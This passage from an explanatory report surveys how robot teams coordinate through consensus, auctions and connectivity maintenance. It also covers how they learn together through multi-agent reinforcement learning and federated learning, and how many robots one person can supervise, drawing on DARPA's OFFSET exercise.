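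Sharing a map is much harder than sharing one number, because the robots must first establish that they are looking at the same wall or doorway. Small groups can do it. Piekarski and colleagues show a dense three-dimensional model of an urban scene, with labelled surfaces, that three robots built together using a system called Kimera-Multi.

### Dividing the areas to search

Once the robots share a picture of the situation, they have to decide which robot goes where. One common method is an auction, in which each robot bids for tasks according to how well placed it is, and the best bid wins. *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out a drawback of the basic version: all the bids have to reach an auctioneer, which brings back a central controller.

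The Consensus-Based Auction Algorithm (CBAA) needs no auctioneer. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) lists it among the best-known methods for fleets in which not every vehicle can communicate with every other. Each robot keeps a list of the best bid so far for each task and the name of the bidder. Neighbours swap lists, and where two lists differ, both robots keep the better bid. This is also a form of consensus, but the robots agree on the best value instead of the average.

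For example, three robots have to search a library, a school and a garage after an earthquake. Each robot bids its driving time to a building in minutes, and the shortest time wins.

| Robot | Library | School | Garage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 5 |

A and B both bid for the library, and C bids for the garage. When B receives A's bid of two minutes, which beats its own bid of three, it gives up the library and bids for the school. Each building now has one robot, and the total driving time is 11 minutes, the lowest possible here. In general, such auctions only come close to the best division, but the robots can run them using local messages.

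Bids can become outdated because each one describes a robot's situation when it was sent. Suppose rubble blocks A's route just after the auction, and A now needs 12 minutes to reach the library. Until A's correction arrives, B's list still shows A as two minutes away, so B drives to the school although it could have reached the library in three minutes. If A's original bid never reaches B, both robots go to the library and neither searches the school. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) cites studies in which lost messages left some tasks duplicated and others unassigned.

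Messages can also arrive in the wrong order, so an old bid that took a slow route may replace a newer one. An asynchronous version of the method timestamps each bid so that a robot can discard the older one. This works well for ordering errors, but a robot may still rely on an outdated bid until the correction reaches it.

Delays do more damage when robots bid for several tasks at once, as they do in a widely used extension called the Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm (CBBA). Robot A might bid one extra minute to search an office because it already plans to search the library next door. If another robot then wins the library, A's bid for the office is no longer valid, so one late message can disrupt both assignments. New tasks can also appear mid-mission, and *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) calls the speed at which the robots reach a new agreement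 critical to performance.

These methods can tolerate a patchy network up to a point. According to *CC-OPI* (2026), CBBA works on networks whose links come and go, as long as information spreads far enough in the time allowed for negotiation. If it doesn't, the plan is substantially worse, both in theory and in experiments. Standard CBBA also assumes that the robots are alike, so a mixed group needs a further step to reassign tasks from robots that can't do them.

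DCIST researchers have tried an alternative in which robots plan in turn. As AUSA describes it, the first robot plans its route and passes the plan to the second, which plans around it and passes both plans to the third. Nikolay Atanasov, one of the researchers, said they can prove that the result is at least 50% as good as the best possible central plan. The guarantee rules out a disastrous plan, but half as good is a low minimum for a search. Planning in turn also takes longer as the group grows, and a robot that misses the earlier plans may repeat another robot's work. The team's later method, Distributed Local Search, adds energy use to the calculation, and its published demonstration is the simulation with mud and wind described earlier.

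People also have to decide what counts as a good bid when they write the scoring formula. Piekarski and colleagues describe a case with one spare robot and two people who could each receive it. A utilitarian rule sends the robot where it improves the score most, while a fairness rule sends it to the person in greater need. The robots can't determine which rule is right by exchanging bids. People's choice of rule may be the most important decision in the system.

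### Keeping the network connected

Consensus and auctions both work less well when the network splits, so some researchers make staying connected part of the robots' task, an approach called connectivity maintenance. The software uses the robots' positions and the quality of their radio links to estimate how a planned move would affect the network. It then limits the move or gives a new position to a robot that relays messages.

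Engineers usually measure how well a group is connected with a number called λ2. To find it, they write a matrix called the Laplacian, with each robot's number of links on the diagonal and −1 wherever two robots share a link. The matrix's eigenvalues are numbers that describe how it stretches or shrinks vectors, and λ2 is the second smallest. It is zero if the group has split and positive otherwise. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) shows that consensus always converges when λ2 is positive.

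For the four robots in a line, λ2 is about 0.59. It would be 4 if every robot could hear every other, and it drops to zero if the middle link fails. λ2 also determines how quickly the robots agree. In the long run, their disagreement shrinks each round by a fraction equal to ε times λ2, or about 15% for the line.

Staying connected limits how far the robots can spread out. If each radio link works over 100 metres, four robots in a line can stretch across 300 metres at most. To look into a building 350 metres from the first robot, they need a fifth robot or must let the scout go out of contact. An aircraft can help keep them connected. In one set-up that Piekarski and colleagues describe, aerial robots moved constantly, solely to keep a team connected while it defended a perimeter. A relay drone linked to all four robots in the line would raise λ2 to about 1.59, and losing any one machine,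 including the drone, would no longer split the group.

The weak point is predicting which radio links will hold. Buildings and jamming can cut links that the software predicted would hold, and the robots may detect the loss only when messages stop arriving. If several robots then turn back to restore contact, the search stops.

DCIST researchers have also worked on letting robots separate and meet from time to time at places fixed in advance. This fits the condition in *Bridge Consensus* because the meetings connect all the robots over time. It is probably the more practical choice among buildings, where constant contact would keep the robots bunched together. But the robots can't pass on new information, including an order to stop, until they next meet.

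Much of DCIST's evidence from those years came from small experiments and simulations. A testbed for resilient networks used five quadrotors (small four-rotor aircraft) and ground robots that monitored them. A patrol with 15 Warthog UGVs took place in simulation. This work shows that the algorithms can run, but it provides little evidence of how dozens of UGVs would cope with jamming in a real town.

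### Central, hierarchical and distributed control

In a central system, every robot reports to one computer, which sends back orders. In a hierarchical system, robots report to group leaders, and the leaders report to a commander. In a fully distributed system, each robot deals only with its neighbours.

A distributed system may send far more messages in total than a centralized one, but no single radio has to handle them all. The line of four robots needed 25 rounds for every estimate to come within 0.1 of the average, or 100 transmissions if each robot transmits once per round. If robot 2 had collected the four numbers, averaged them and sent the answer back along the line, eight transmissions would have been enough. With 20 robots, however, a central computer has to receive 20 reports and send 20 orders in each cycle, while a commander with four group leaders handles only four of each.

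*2026世界机器人大会* (陈, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes how researchers and company founders discussed this trade-off at the World Robot Conference. Yu Huan, co-founder of a drone company in Hangzhou, said that central dispatch puts more strain on communication and scheduling as the number of drones grows, and that a failure at the centre can affect the whole group. He preferred drones that observe for themselves and exchange only necessary information with those nearby. Lü Feng, who runs a logistics-robot company, said that two robots making their own decisions can meet in a narrow passage and keep yielding to each other, so that neither gets through. Such conflicts increase with the number of robots, and he warned that a system that works with ten may not work with a hundred.

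Both men sell robots, but Lü was describing a problem with his own kind of product, which makes his warning more credible. The problem also matters more for UGVs than for aircraft, which can pass at different heights. A fixed rule, such as giving way to the robot with the lower number, would work for two robots. If each has a queue behind it, a central planner that can see the whole alley is better at working out which queue can reverse.

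| | Central | Hierarchical | Fully distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message load | Few messages per decision, but all pass through one point | Leaders share the load | Often more messages in total, spread across the group |
| If one machine fails | Losing the centre can stop everyone | Losing a leader strands its group unless another robot takes over | The rest can continue, unless the lost robot was the only link between two parts |
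| How easily a person can understand it | One plan and one record to inspect | One plan per group, with summaries that may hide detail | No single plan to inspect, and robots may hold different pictures |

The strongest argument for keeping some central control is that it makes the group's behavior easier to understand. After a mistake in a central system, an investigator can read the plan and see what information it was based on. In a distributed auction, the robots might leave the school unsearched because B never received a message, and an investigator would have to compare several robots' records to discover that. A hierarchy is a reasonable compromise for a military unit, which is already organized that way, as long as the robots have a rule for replacing a lost leader.

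China's robot wolves may have such a structure. SpaceWar, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that a "pack leader" at the front gathers information about targets and sends back images. But this robot doesn't necessarily give orders, so we can't tell from the name "pack leader" alone how the group makes decisions.

### Coordination without communication

Zhang Wei of the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) stated the aim of "coordination without communication" for the Atlas, the swarm of 96 aerial drones in the same television programme, rather than for the robot wolves. eWeek's *China Unveils Rifle-Armed Robot Dog ‘Wolf Packs’ for AI Warfare* (2026) takes the English wording from the South China Morning Post. The Chinese wording in 吳's Hong Kong news report, *有片｜「阿特拉斯」無人機蜂群作戰系統首亮相 單人可操控96架*, is closer to "able to interact without communications", and the report adds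 that the drones should be able to finish a task with no signal. The wolves do communicate, working as a team through "real-time information sharing", according to CGTN's *China's machine 'wolf pack' unveiled for urban combat* (2026).

Robots can easily coordinate without messages in some ways, such as following a timetable or watching neighbours that are in view. Coordinating with a teammate that is out of sight and may have changed its plan is harder. Each robot then has to predict what the others will do, using a model of their goals, the rules they follow and what they have probably seen.

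Suppose two search robots have lost contact and are approaching the same pair of corridors from different sides. Both carry the rule that robot 1 takes the left corridor and robot 2 takes the right, so they can split the search without exchanging messages. But suppose robot 1 finds the left corridor blocked and takes the right one instead. Robot 2 can't see the blockage and also goes right, so they search the same corridor twice. Even a perfect copy of the rules and a model of robot 1 aren't enough for robot 2 to avoid this overlap, unless it can infer the blockage from something it sees.

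Identical models can also cause trouble, as with the two robots that kept giving way to each other. They need a way to break the tie that both expect. Training robots together can help them predict one another better, but those predictions may fail when a teammate is damaged or runs different software.

The public evidence doesn't show that the Atlas's drones can coordinate without communicating, since none of the accounts cited here describes a run with the radios switched off. 吳 reports that in the March 2026 demonstration the control algorithm let the drones exchange information and adjust their positions in real time. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* treats even the basic performance as a Chinese claim.

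CETC's own assessment is also more modest than the slogan. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute said swarms of identical drones could recover by themselves from losses and communication disruptions. The institute said that keeping mixed swarms working where an enemy denies them signals was still a challenge, and it complained of too much hype in the industry. Recovering from disruptions is useful, but the claim that a swarm can do so is much weaker than the claim that it can work without communication. A good test would be to switch off the radios, block a route that only one drone can see, and compare the swarm with a group following a fixed script. If the two groups did equally well, the predictions would not have improved performance.

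## How do robots learn together, and what do they share?

Engineers write consensus and auction rules in advance, but robots can also learn to coordinate. "Distributed learning" can mean two different ways of doing this. A team can train together before deployment, usually in a simulator, with its skills staying fixed afterwards. Alternatively, robots can share what they learn while deployed, so that after one gets stuck in wet clay, all of them drive differently on it.

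Most of the research on robot teams discussed below concerns training before the robots are used, while a phrase such as "the robots learn from each other" suggests that they share what they learn during use. An observer can easily confuse the two, because ten robots that trained together and now run identical, fixed software may cooperate smoothly without ever learning anything from one another.

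### Training a team to search

In machine learning, a policy is the learned rule a robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Reinforcement learning builds a policy by having the robot try actions and rewarding good results. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several robots at once, with each robot's actions affecting the others' results.

Suppose four small robots have to search an office building after an earthquake. A simulator treats the floor as a grid, and at every step each robot moves one square or waits. The team earns points for every square that a robot sees for the first time, and loses points for collisions and for time taken. At first the robots move at random. After each attempt, the learning algorithm makes the moves that led to high scores a little more likely, and it needs many attempts. *SACHI* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated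 teams with co-authors from the US Army, allowed up to two million steps.

People still decide what counts as success. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos (2026) trained simulated warehouse robots with a reward that gave points for moving towards a destination and for arriving, and deducted them for collisions and unfinished tasks. If the collision penalty is too heavy, robots can learn to avoid collisions by standing still. Kraus and Kuckling (2026) explain in *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* that a reward that measures only the outcome may give robots too little to learn from early on, while one that also prescribes how to do the job can lead them to score well without doing what the designer wanted.

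A good search policy should also work in unfamiliar buildings. *Latent Space Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Exploration* (2026) tested this with ten simulated robots on hand-drawn maps full of circles, triangles and sharp corners that were absent from the training maps. It reports that the robots did about as well on these as on familiar maps rated 0.3 to 0.4 on its difficulty scale. This is decent evidence that the robots had not simply memorised the training maps, but the drawn maps leave out physical obstacles such as mud and sticking doors.

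**Each learner's world keeps changing.** Robots A and B reach a corridor with one room on the left and one on the right. The team scores 2 if they split up and 1 if they enter the same room. Early in training, B goes right 90% of the time, so A learns to go left, which scores 1.9 on average, compared with 1.1 for going right. But B is learning too, and later it goes left 80% of the time. Now A would average 1.2 by going left and 1.8 by going right, so its earlier experience is misleading even though the building hasn't changed. The usual proofs that reinforcement learning settles on a good policy assume a stable world, and, as Gupta and colleagues point out, teammates that learn at the same time violate that assumption.

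**A team reward doesn't show how much each robot contributed.** If the four robots search 20 rooms in an hour and each receives the same 20 points, a robot that spent the hour parked at the entrance learns to stay parked. One remedy is a difference reward, which gives each robot the team's score minus the score the team would have had without it. If the other three would still have searched 20 rooms, the parked robot gets zero. If it was relaying messages and the others would have searched only 12 rooms without it, it gets 8.

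A simulator can rerun the hour without the parked robot, but nobody can do that in a real building. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, 2026) uses an approximation that needs no radio. Each robot times how long it spends avoiding collisions and how long it then spends on useful work, and uses these times to estimate how much it helped or hindered the group.

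### Centralised training and value decomposition

Researchers now deal with both problems mainly through centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm has access to everything in the simulator, including what every robot observes and does. After training, each robot acts only on its own observations.

Value decomposition is a common way to do this. The algorithm learns a score for the whole team's actions, but builds it out of separate scores that the robots can take away with them. In the simplest version the team's score is a sum:

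Q_tot(o, a) = Σ_i Q_i(o_i, a_i)

- i stands for each robot in turn.
- o_i is what robot i observes, and a_i is an action it could take.
- Q_i is robot i's score for that action, roughly the future reward it adds.
- Q_tot is the predicted future reward for the whole team, and o and a stand for all the robots' observations and actions together.

During training, the algorithm compares Q_tot with the rewards the team receives and corrects all the individual scores together, which divides the credit among the robots. During the search, each robot needs only its own Q_i and takes the action with the highest score. Because Q_tot is the sum of the individual scores, it is highest when each robot takes its own highest-scoring action. QMIX, a widely used refinement, replaces the sum with a learned formula in which raising one robot's score can never lower the team's.

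Such a sum cannot represent some kinds of teamwork. In the corridor with two rooms, each way of splitting up scores 2 and each way of sharing a room scores 1. Together, the two ways of splitting up use A's left score, A's right score, B's left score and B's right score once each, so these four numbers would have to add up to 4. The two ways of sharing a room use the same four numbers once each, so they would also have to add up to 2, which is impossible.

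A fixed rule, such as "A always goes left", solves this case but doesn't help when the right choice depends on something each robot knows only about itself. In *Action-Graph Policies*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) tested such a case with six simulated agents, each with a random private number that could represent its battery level. The two agents with the highest numbers had to act, and the other four had to stay put. If every agent acts when its own number is in the top third of the range, exactly two of them act only 33% of the time. Better training can't fix this, because no agent can see the others' numbers.

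### From the Army's 2020 method to the work of 2026

Six years earlier, the US Army was already trying to reduce the time that centralised learning takes. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army advances learning capabilities of drone swarms* (2020) explains that existing methods had to pool data from the entire swarm at one central learner, which took far too long. Jemin George of the laboratory and partners at two universities split the swarm into small groups. Each group ran its own learning loop in parallel with the others, and a further step combined the groups' controllers into one for the whole swarm.

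Compared with central learning, the method cut learning time by 80% and limited the loss in performance to 5%. That is a good tradeoff if the figures hold up, but the announcement did not give the number of vehicles or the experimental setting. The method also solves an equation from classical control theory, which suits problems such as keeping vehicles in formation better than deciding which of several rooms to search. It is more a part of the field's history than of current work, although the idea of learning in groups has lasted.

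A coordination graph is a network of links that determines which robots take account of one another. Gupta and colleagues give each possible action of each agent its own point in the graph, and the software learns which actions go well together and which conflict. In the test with six agents, it chose the right two 95.7% of the time, compared with 23% to 45% for the other methods. When the researchers removed the links between agents, performance fell to about the level of agents acting independently, so the improvement comes from exchanging information just before acting. Real robots would have to do that by radio at every decision, which is impossible for a robot behind a concrete wall.

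*SACHI*, by the same group, has a similar limitation. Gupta and colleagues note that the agents need no explicit communication protocol because they coordinate inside one shared model, but that model reads what all the agents observe, so separate vehicles would need some way to send it their observations. In one task, which resembles dividing up a search area, agents had to spread out so that each occupied a different zone, although all the zones looked alike from nearby. *SACHI* scored −0.37, where closer to zero is better, compared with −2.57 for QMIX, though an earlier graph method did equally well at −0.36.

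Some of the same researchers tested whether a language model could suggest the links before training starts. In *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna, 2026), the model receives a short description of what each agent observes and returns a table of numbers indicating how closely each pair should coordinate. They report better performance on four simulated tasks and found that models with 1.5 billion parameters, small by current standards, were good enough. An onboard computer might run a model of that size, but it would still need descriptions from every robot.

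Many research robots have too little memory to store a single photograph. Shtossel and Kaminka therefore gave each of a robot's eight distance sensors its own small learner. Each learner recommends a direction when another robot comes too close, and a fixed procedure merges the eight recommendations. If each sensor distinguishes nine situations, a single learner would have to track about 43 million combinations, while the eight small learners need 72 entries in total.

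They tested this with 4 to 36 simulated robots collecting pucks in three small arenas. After twelve simulated hours of learning, the modular robots did about as well as a standard, hand-written avoidance rule in two arenas and worse in the third. In the first arena, with up to twelve robots, choosing a direction at random worked as well as any other method. The modular approach does save memory, but it isn't safe to assume that learning adds much, because the groups of ground robots that armies have shown working together often have fewer than twelve members.

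A team that trains with perfect radio may fail when messages are lost, so researchers now deliberately drop messages during training. Sun and colleagues divided their warehouse robots into groups. When a message from another group fails to arrive, a small neural network estimates its contents from earlier messages. A higher-level policy then uses all the information from outside the group to pick one option from a short list, and the group plans its moves around that option. If the list had eight options, at most three bits of outside information could affect the plan. This limits the harm a wrong estimate can do, but it may also discard useful information.

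Grouping also reduces radio traffic. If 100 robots all sent their data to one another, they would send 9,900 robot reports at every step. With five groups, at most 400 reports cross between groups. In simulations with 40 to 100 robots and 20% of messages lost, there were no collisions. This is partly because a separate safety filter checks every planned move one step ahead and changes it if it might cause a crash. More importantly, messages are lost only between groups in the simulation, and each group's coordinator is assumed to always know where all its robots are, however far apart they are. That assumption would probably be the first to fail among buildings.

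In *UC-PSRO*, Jiang (2026) trained 25 simulated aircraft to arrive at a destination together, and increased the share of broken radio links as training went on. The trained group succeeded 35% of the time with perfect links and 62% of the time with three-quarters of the links broken, though results varied widely between the five training runs. If losing messages helps, the messages were presumably confusing the aircraft, and Jiang suspects that the training simply taught each one to act more decisively by itself. A simple hand-written controller that steered towards the destination and kept away from hazards and neighbours succeeded every time, however many links were broken.

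### From the simulator to real ground

All the 2026 results so far come from simulation. Researchers call the difference between a simulator and the real world the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) argues that it consists of many smaller gaps, one for each physical effect the simulator gets wrong. For a ground robot, these might include how tyres grip wet leaves, how low sun affects a camera and how long a motor takes to respond. In a team, if every robot behaves slightly differently from its simulated version, each must also work with teammates that behave differently from those it trained with.

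One common way to prepare a policy trained in simulation for real robots is to vary friction, lighting and other conditions at random during training, so that the real world looks like one more variation. *IDEA* (2026) instead matches what an action achieves in the simulator with what the same action achieves on the real robot, and reports no collisions when a team moved from simulation to real hardware. In *World-Task Factorization for Robot Learning* (2026), a small quadcopter located targets and a ground robot fetched them, and a policy learned in simulation succeeded in all eight real runs. This result is encouraging, but it can't rule out frequent failures, because a policy that failed one time in five would still have about a 17% chance of eight successes in a row.

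Kraus and Kuckling's tests are closer to a swarm, since each robot carried its own copy of the policy and used only its own sensors. To avoid having to write a reward, they had a person demonstrate the desired behaviour in a simulator, with commands such as "come here" or "spread out". One program then learned to distinguish the demonstrations from the robots' attempts, and the robots' policy earned reward whenever that program mistook an attempt for a demonstration. The researchers then ran the policies on three wheeled robots in a walled arena of two metres by four, where they performed about as well as in simulation. But the researchers left the hardest task, collecting items, out of the real tests, and one policy meant to make the robots disperse made them cluster instead. A safety layer also took over whenever a robot was about to hit something.

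None of these studies attempts the very large step from three robots on a flat floor to dozens in a shelled town. *Position* (2026) concludes that engineers should treat training as a continuing process. It argues that training in varied simulations still relies on closing the gap between simulation and reality before the robot goes to work, whereas hardware wears out, conditions change and new things turn up. Battlefields fit that description. But a robot that keeps learning also moves away from its tested version, so each update raises the question of whether to test it again.

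### Sharing lessons between robots in use

Robots in use can send one another several kinds of information, and only some of it is learning.

| What one robot sends | Example | What changes in the others |
|---|---|---|
| A map entry | This lane is flooded | They avoid this lane and drive as before everywhere else |
| Training examples | 500 images of wet clay, with a record of how much the wheels slipped | Nothing, until somebody or something retrains their software on the images |
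| A model update | New values for the numbers inside the driving software | They drive differently wherever the ground looks like wet clay |

Federated learning uses model updates. Each machine trains on its own data and shares the resulting changes in place of the data. Researchers at Google developed the best-known version, federated averaging, with mobile phones in mind. A server sends every robot the same model, each robot trains it further on what it has seen, and the server averages the results:

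w = Σ_k (n_k/n) w_k

- k stands for each robot in turn.
- w_k is the model after robot k has trained it. It is a long list of numbers, and the formula applies to each of them.
- n_k is the number of examples robot k trained on, and n is the total for all the robots.
- w is the new shared model, which the server sends back for the next round.

Suppose two unarmed supply robots combine their values for one of those numbers, which sets how strongly a robot slows down when the ground looks wet. Robot 1 has 300 examples, mostly from paved roads, and has arrived at 0.2. Robot 2 has 100 examples from muddy tracks and has arrived at 0.6. The new value is (300/400) × 0.2 + (100/400) × 0.6 = 0.3. Robot 1 will now slow down a little more on wet ground, although it has never been stuck in mud.

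The server never receives the images, which helps if they are secret or too large to send. But models can also be large. One with five million numbers at four bytes each takes up 20 megabytes, and a radio link of one megabit per second would need nearly three minutes to send it once. If the link also carries video or urgent messages, the robots might do better to wait and send their models when they are back at base.

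The server is also a central point that can fail, but robots can do without it by applying the consensus rule from the previous section to their models. To give robot 1 more weight for its larger number of examples, the two robots average both the number of examples times the learned value, which is 60 for each robot, and the number of examples, which averages 200. Dividing the first average by the second, 60 by 200, gives 0.3 again.

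As with any consensus method, if a hill blocks communication between two halves of a group, each half settles on its own model, so two robots that look identical may react differently to the same puddle. Averaging also works properly only if all the robots started from the same model, because networks trained separately may store the same skill in different parts of the network.

### Forgetting, uneven data and bad updates

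A neural network stores all its skills in the same set of numbers, so learning a new skill can damage an old one. A robot that trains only on snow for a week may get worse on sand, and no one notices until it next drives on sand. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. They can reduce it by mixing old examples into the new training, protecting the numbers that matter most for old skills, or adding a separate module for each new skill. Each method uses more memory or makes the network less flexible. When robots share what they learn, an update from the robot in the snow can make the whole fleet worse on sand.

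Uneven data causes trouble even when every robot works perfectly. In the example with two supply robots, 0.2 was right for paved roads and 0.6 for mud, but the shared value of 0.3 is right for neither. It was nearer to 0.2 only because robot 1 had driven more. A robot that repeats one easy supply route every night can influence the shared model more than one that has just discovered a difficult route, even though the other robots could learn more from the second robot's data. Robots often do better when they share general skills but keep part of the model local for their own adjustments, instead of all using one average.

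Some updates are wrong. Suppose a third robot with a faulty wheel sensor contributes a value of 5, also from 100 examples. The shared value jumps from 0.3 to 1.24, and the two healthy robots start slowing to a crawl when they see a puddle. An opponent who took control of a robot could cause the same kind of harm on purpose. The usual defences are to check that an update comes from a genuine member of the group, to limit how far any single robot can move the average, and to use a measure that ignores extremes, such as the median, which is 0.6 for the values 0.2, 0.6 and 5.

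The first robot to meet something new will send an unusual update, just as a faulty robot might. A filter strict enough to stop every faulty robot will therefore also discard the most valuable lessons. Federated learning keeps the data on the robots, so nobody at the server can look at the images to tell a fault from a discovery. A cautious army would hold doubtful updates and have people examine them before they spread. This is slower, but the delay seems justified for software that labels people or vehicles, because an error there would make many robots file the same mistaken report.

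### How much of this have armies shown?

DARPA's Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning programme, announced in 2021, funded research on software agents that each learn something different and pass it on to the rest. This shows that DARPA wants software that can learn this way, but the research was exploratory and did not put a fleet of vehicles into service.

The closest thing to a military demonstration was a trial that Britain, Australia and the United States held under their AUKUS defence pact in April 2023, at Upavon in southern England. Drones used image-recognition software to find and track military vehicles on the ground. The UK government said the three countries retrained models while the drones were in flight and exchanged models with each other. It called both world firsts.

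The software was retrained during the exercise, not just before it, and the countries shared what was learned by exchanging models. But the announcement does not specify whether software on the drones did the retraining or engineers on the ground did it and sent the result to the drones. It also gives no detection rates from before and after. The retrained software recognised objects from the air, which is a different skill from steering a vehicle through rubble, where a mistake has immediate consequences.

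The most relevant claim about ground vehicles comes from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme. In January 2026 its manager, Stuart Young, said that retraining a model for a new environment now takes a day instead of the usual weeks, DARPA reported. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) describes this as a system that "can adapt to new terrain in about one day", which makes it sound as if the vehicles teach themselves. DARPA's account describes a faster way for the military to prepare robots for unfamiliar terrain. It doesn't specify who does the retraining, but the most natural reading is that engineers collect data, retrain the model and load it onto the vehicles.

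RACER vehicles do adjust to their surroundings by themselves in a more limited way. The software predicts what the sensors can't see, for instance that a road continues over the crest of a hill, and slows the vehicle when the evidence is uncertain. A fixed model can adjust speed this way without learning on the spot. DARPA has not claimed that one RACER vehicle learns from what happened to another. It also hasn't published how much driving data the one-day retraining needs or how much better the vehicles drive afterwards.

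A one-day turnaround is still valuable. If a vehicle gets stuck on Monday and the whole fleet has better software on Wednesday, soldiers may not care that engineers had to do the retraining. People can also inspect the new model before it goes out. But updates depend on a connection to the people who do the retraining, and a robot cut off behind a hill keeps running its old software. On the public evidence, ground robots in service so far share maps and receive centrally prepared software, and no army has shown one ground robot improving another's behaviour in the field without people in between.

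## How many robots can one person supervise?

Robots that coordinate and learn still need people to give them tasks and help them out of trouble. In Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026), retired US Army colonel Dave Rowland and retired command sergeant major Brian Hester argue that a brigade can't expand its use of autonomous vehicles if each one needs a soldier's constant control. They expect soldiers to progress from operating single machines to supervising several, and eventually to commanding whole formations. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can supervise before performance falls.

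### A first estimate

A simple formula gives a rough value:

FO = NT/IT + 1

- FO is the fan-out.
- NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work alone before it needs attention.
- IT, the interaction time, is how long a person takes to attend to it.

Suppose each robot in a search can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While the first robot works alone, the operator has time to attend to six others, so the fan-out is 7. If thick smoke raises the interaction time to 60 seconds, the fan-out drops to 3, and an operator who set out with seven robots has four too many. Smoke would probably shorten the neglect time as well. If the neglect time fell to 60 seconds, the fan-out would be 2.

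The formula assumes that the robots ask for help at evenly spaced times, but real requests bunch together. If both times vary at random around the same averages of 120 and 20 seconds, a standard queueing model predicts that a robot will wait an average of about 32 seconds for the operator's attention. Only about five of the seven robots will be working at any moment. The operator will still be idle for almost a fifth of the time, because sometimes no robot needs help.

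Switching between robots also takes time. If an operator needs ten seconds to work out where the next robot is and what it was doing, the interaction time becomes 30 seconds and the fan-out is 5. The formula also treats the robots as independent. If one relays messages for three others, a single fault can produce four requests for help.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, point out that fan-out varies too much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour for one number to apply everywhere. Their experiments suggest that recent events matter too. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort from 1 to 7.

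When the number of drones had just gone down slightly, people tended to report as much effort as usual for the new number, or more, as if the harder clip were still affecting them. After a small increase, they reported the usual effort or less. These differences faded with larger changes, but accuracy fell after an increase of eight or more drones and rose after a decrease of that size. The effects were modest, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of this kind of monitoring. Still, the results are a reason to be careful when half a swarm regains radio contact and suddenly reappears on an operator's screen.

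### One commander and about a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from the last field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, held from 3 to 19 November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. One person at a time, called the swarm commander, directed small aircraft and ground robots that searched the town for information, hazards and a high-value target. The robots were cheap commercial models costing roughly $750 to $3,900 each.

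According to the paper's main text, the swarms included up to 139 aircraft, 44 ground robots and 100 virtual vehicles, which existed only in a simulator but took orders like the real ones. But in the appendix's shift-by-shift list, the largest physical swarm had 110 aircraft and 30 ground robots, with 50 virtual vehicles added, and two commanders shared that shift. When a commander worked alone and the team recorded workload, the physical swarm had at most 93 vehicles, except on one windy day when the team prepared 118 but flew only two before cutting the number to 81. No more than ten of the vehicles in these shifts were ground robots.

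The figure of 100 therefore depends partly on the simulator. On 16 November one commander sent out 103 different vehicles in a two-hour shift, after the team had added 30 virtual ones to the 91 real ones. The next day a commander had more than 100 vehicles following orders at once, but all of them were virtual, and virtual vehicles never block each other's way. Still, the commander on 16 November launched 74 physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once, which is a considerable achievement. But the study is much better evidence about supervising aircraft than about supervising ground robots.

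#### Orders as preset plays

The commander could manage this many vehicles because the system offered preset orders. Designers often call these orders "plays", as in American football, while Adams and colleagues call them "tactics". The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a three-dimensional model of the town. To search the outside of a building, they pointed a hand controller at it and chose "Surveil" from a menu. A central program called the dispatcher then picked nearby vehicles with suitable cameras. Each vehicle planned its own route, and when an aircraft's battery ran low, another could take its place.

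The team also wrote a mission plan before each shift and tested it in a simulator. The plan grouped many plays into phases, and the commander started each phase with a signal. On 16 November the first eight plays sent out dozens of vehicles within seconds. The commander could also give orders to individual vehicles, such as "Stop" or "Nudge". "Nudge" moved a blocked vehicle a short way so that it could plan a new route.

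A play lets a commander direct several robots at once. Suppose a play takes 20 seconds to set up and keeps eight robots busy for ten minutes. Applied to groups instead of single robots, the formula gives 600/20 + 1 = 31 groups, or 248 robots. But if the commander has to pick the eight robots by hand, at 20 seconds each, setup takes 160 seconds, and the commander can manage only four groups, or 32 robots.

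At Fort Campbell, too, the dispatcher in some shifts assigned real and virtual vehicles to the same play, although launching a real one could endanger people in the launch area. The commander then had to select virtual vehicles one by one, and later described feeling "red lined" in such periods. Both commanders said choosing vehicles individually increased their workload. So a high fan-out depends on whether the commander can trust the software to choose the robots.

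The Army is also working on letting soldiers give robots spoken or written orders. In August 2026 its research laboratory demonstrated technology for directing air and ground teams in ordinary language, which it hopes will reduce soldiers' workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*. Saying "search the school" could well be faster than working through a menu, but finding out why a robot has stopped outside would take just as long.

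The dispatcher is also a reason to doubt that OFFSET's vehicles meet the strict definition of a swarm. It relayed orders and position reports over a mobile-phone network, and whenever the network restarted, the team had to restart the dispatcher and every vehicle.

#### How the team measured workload

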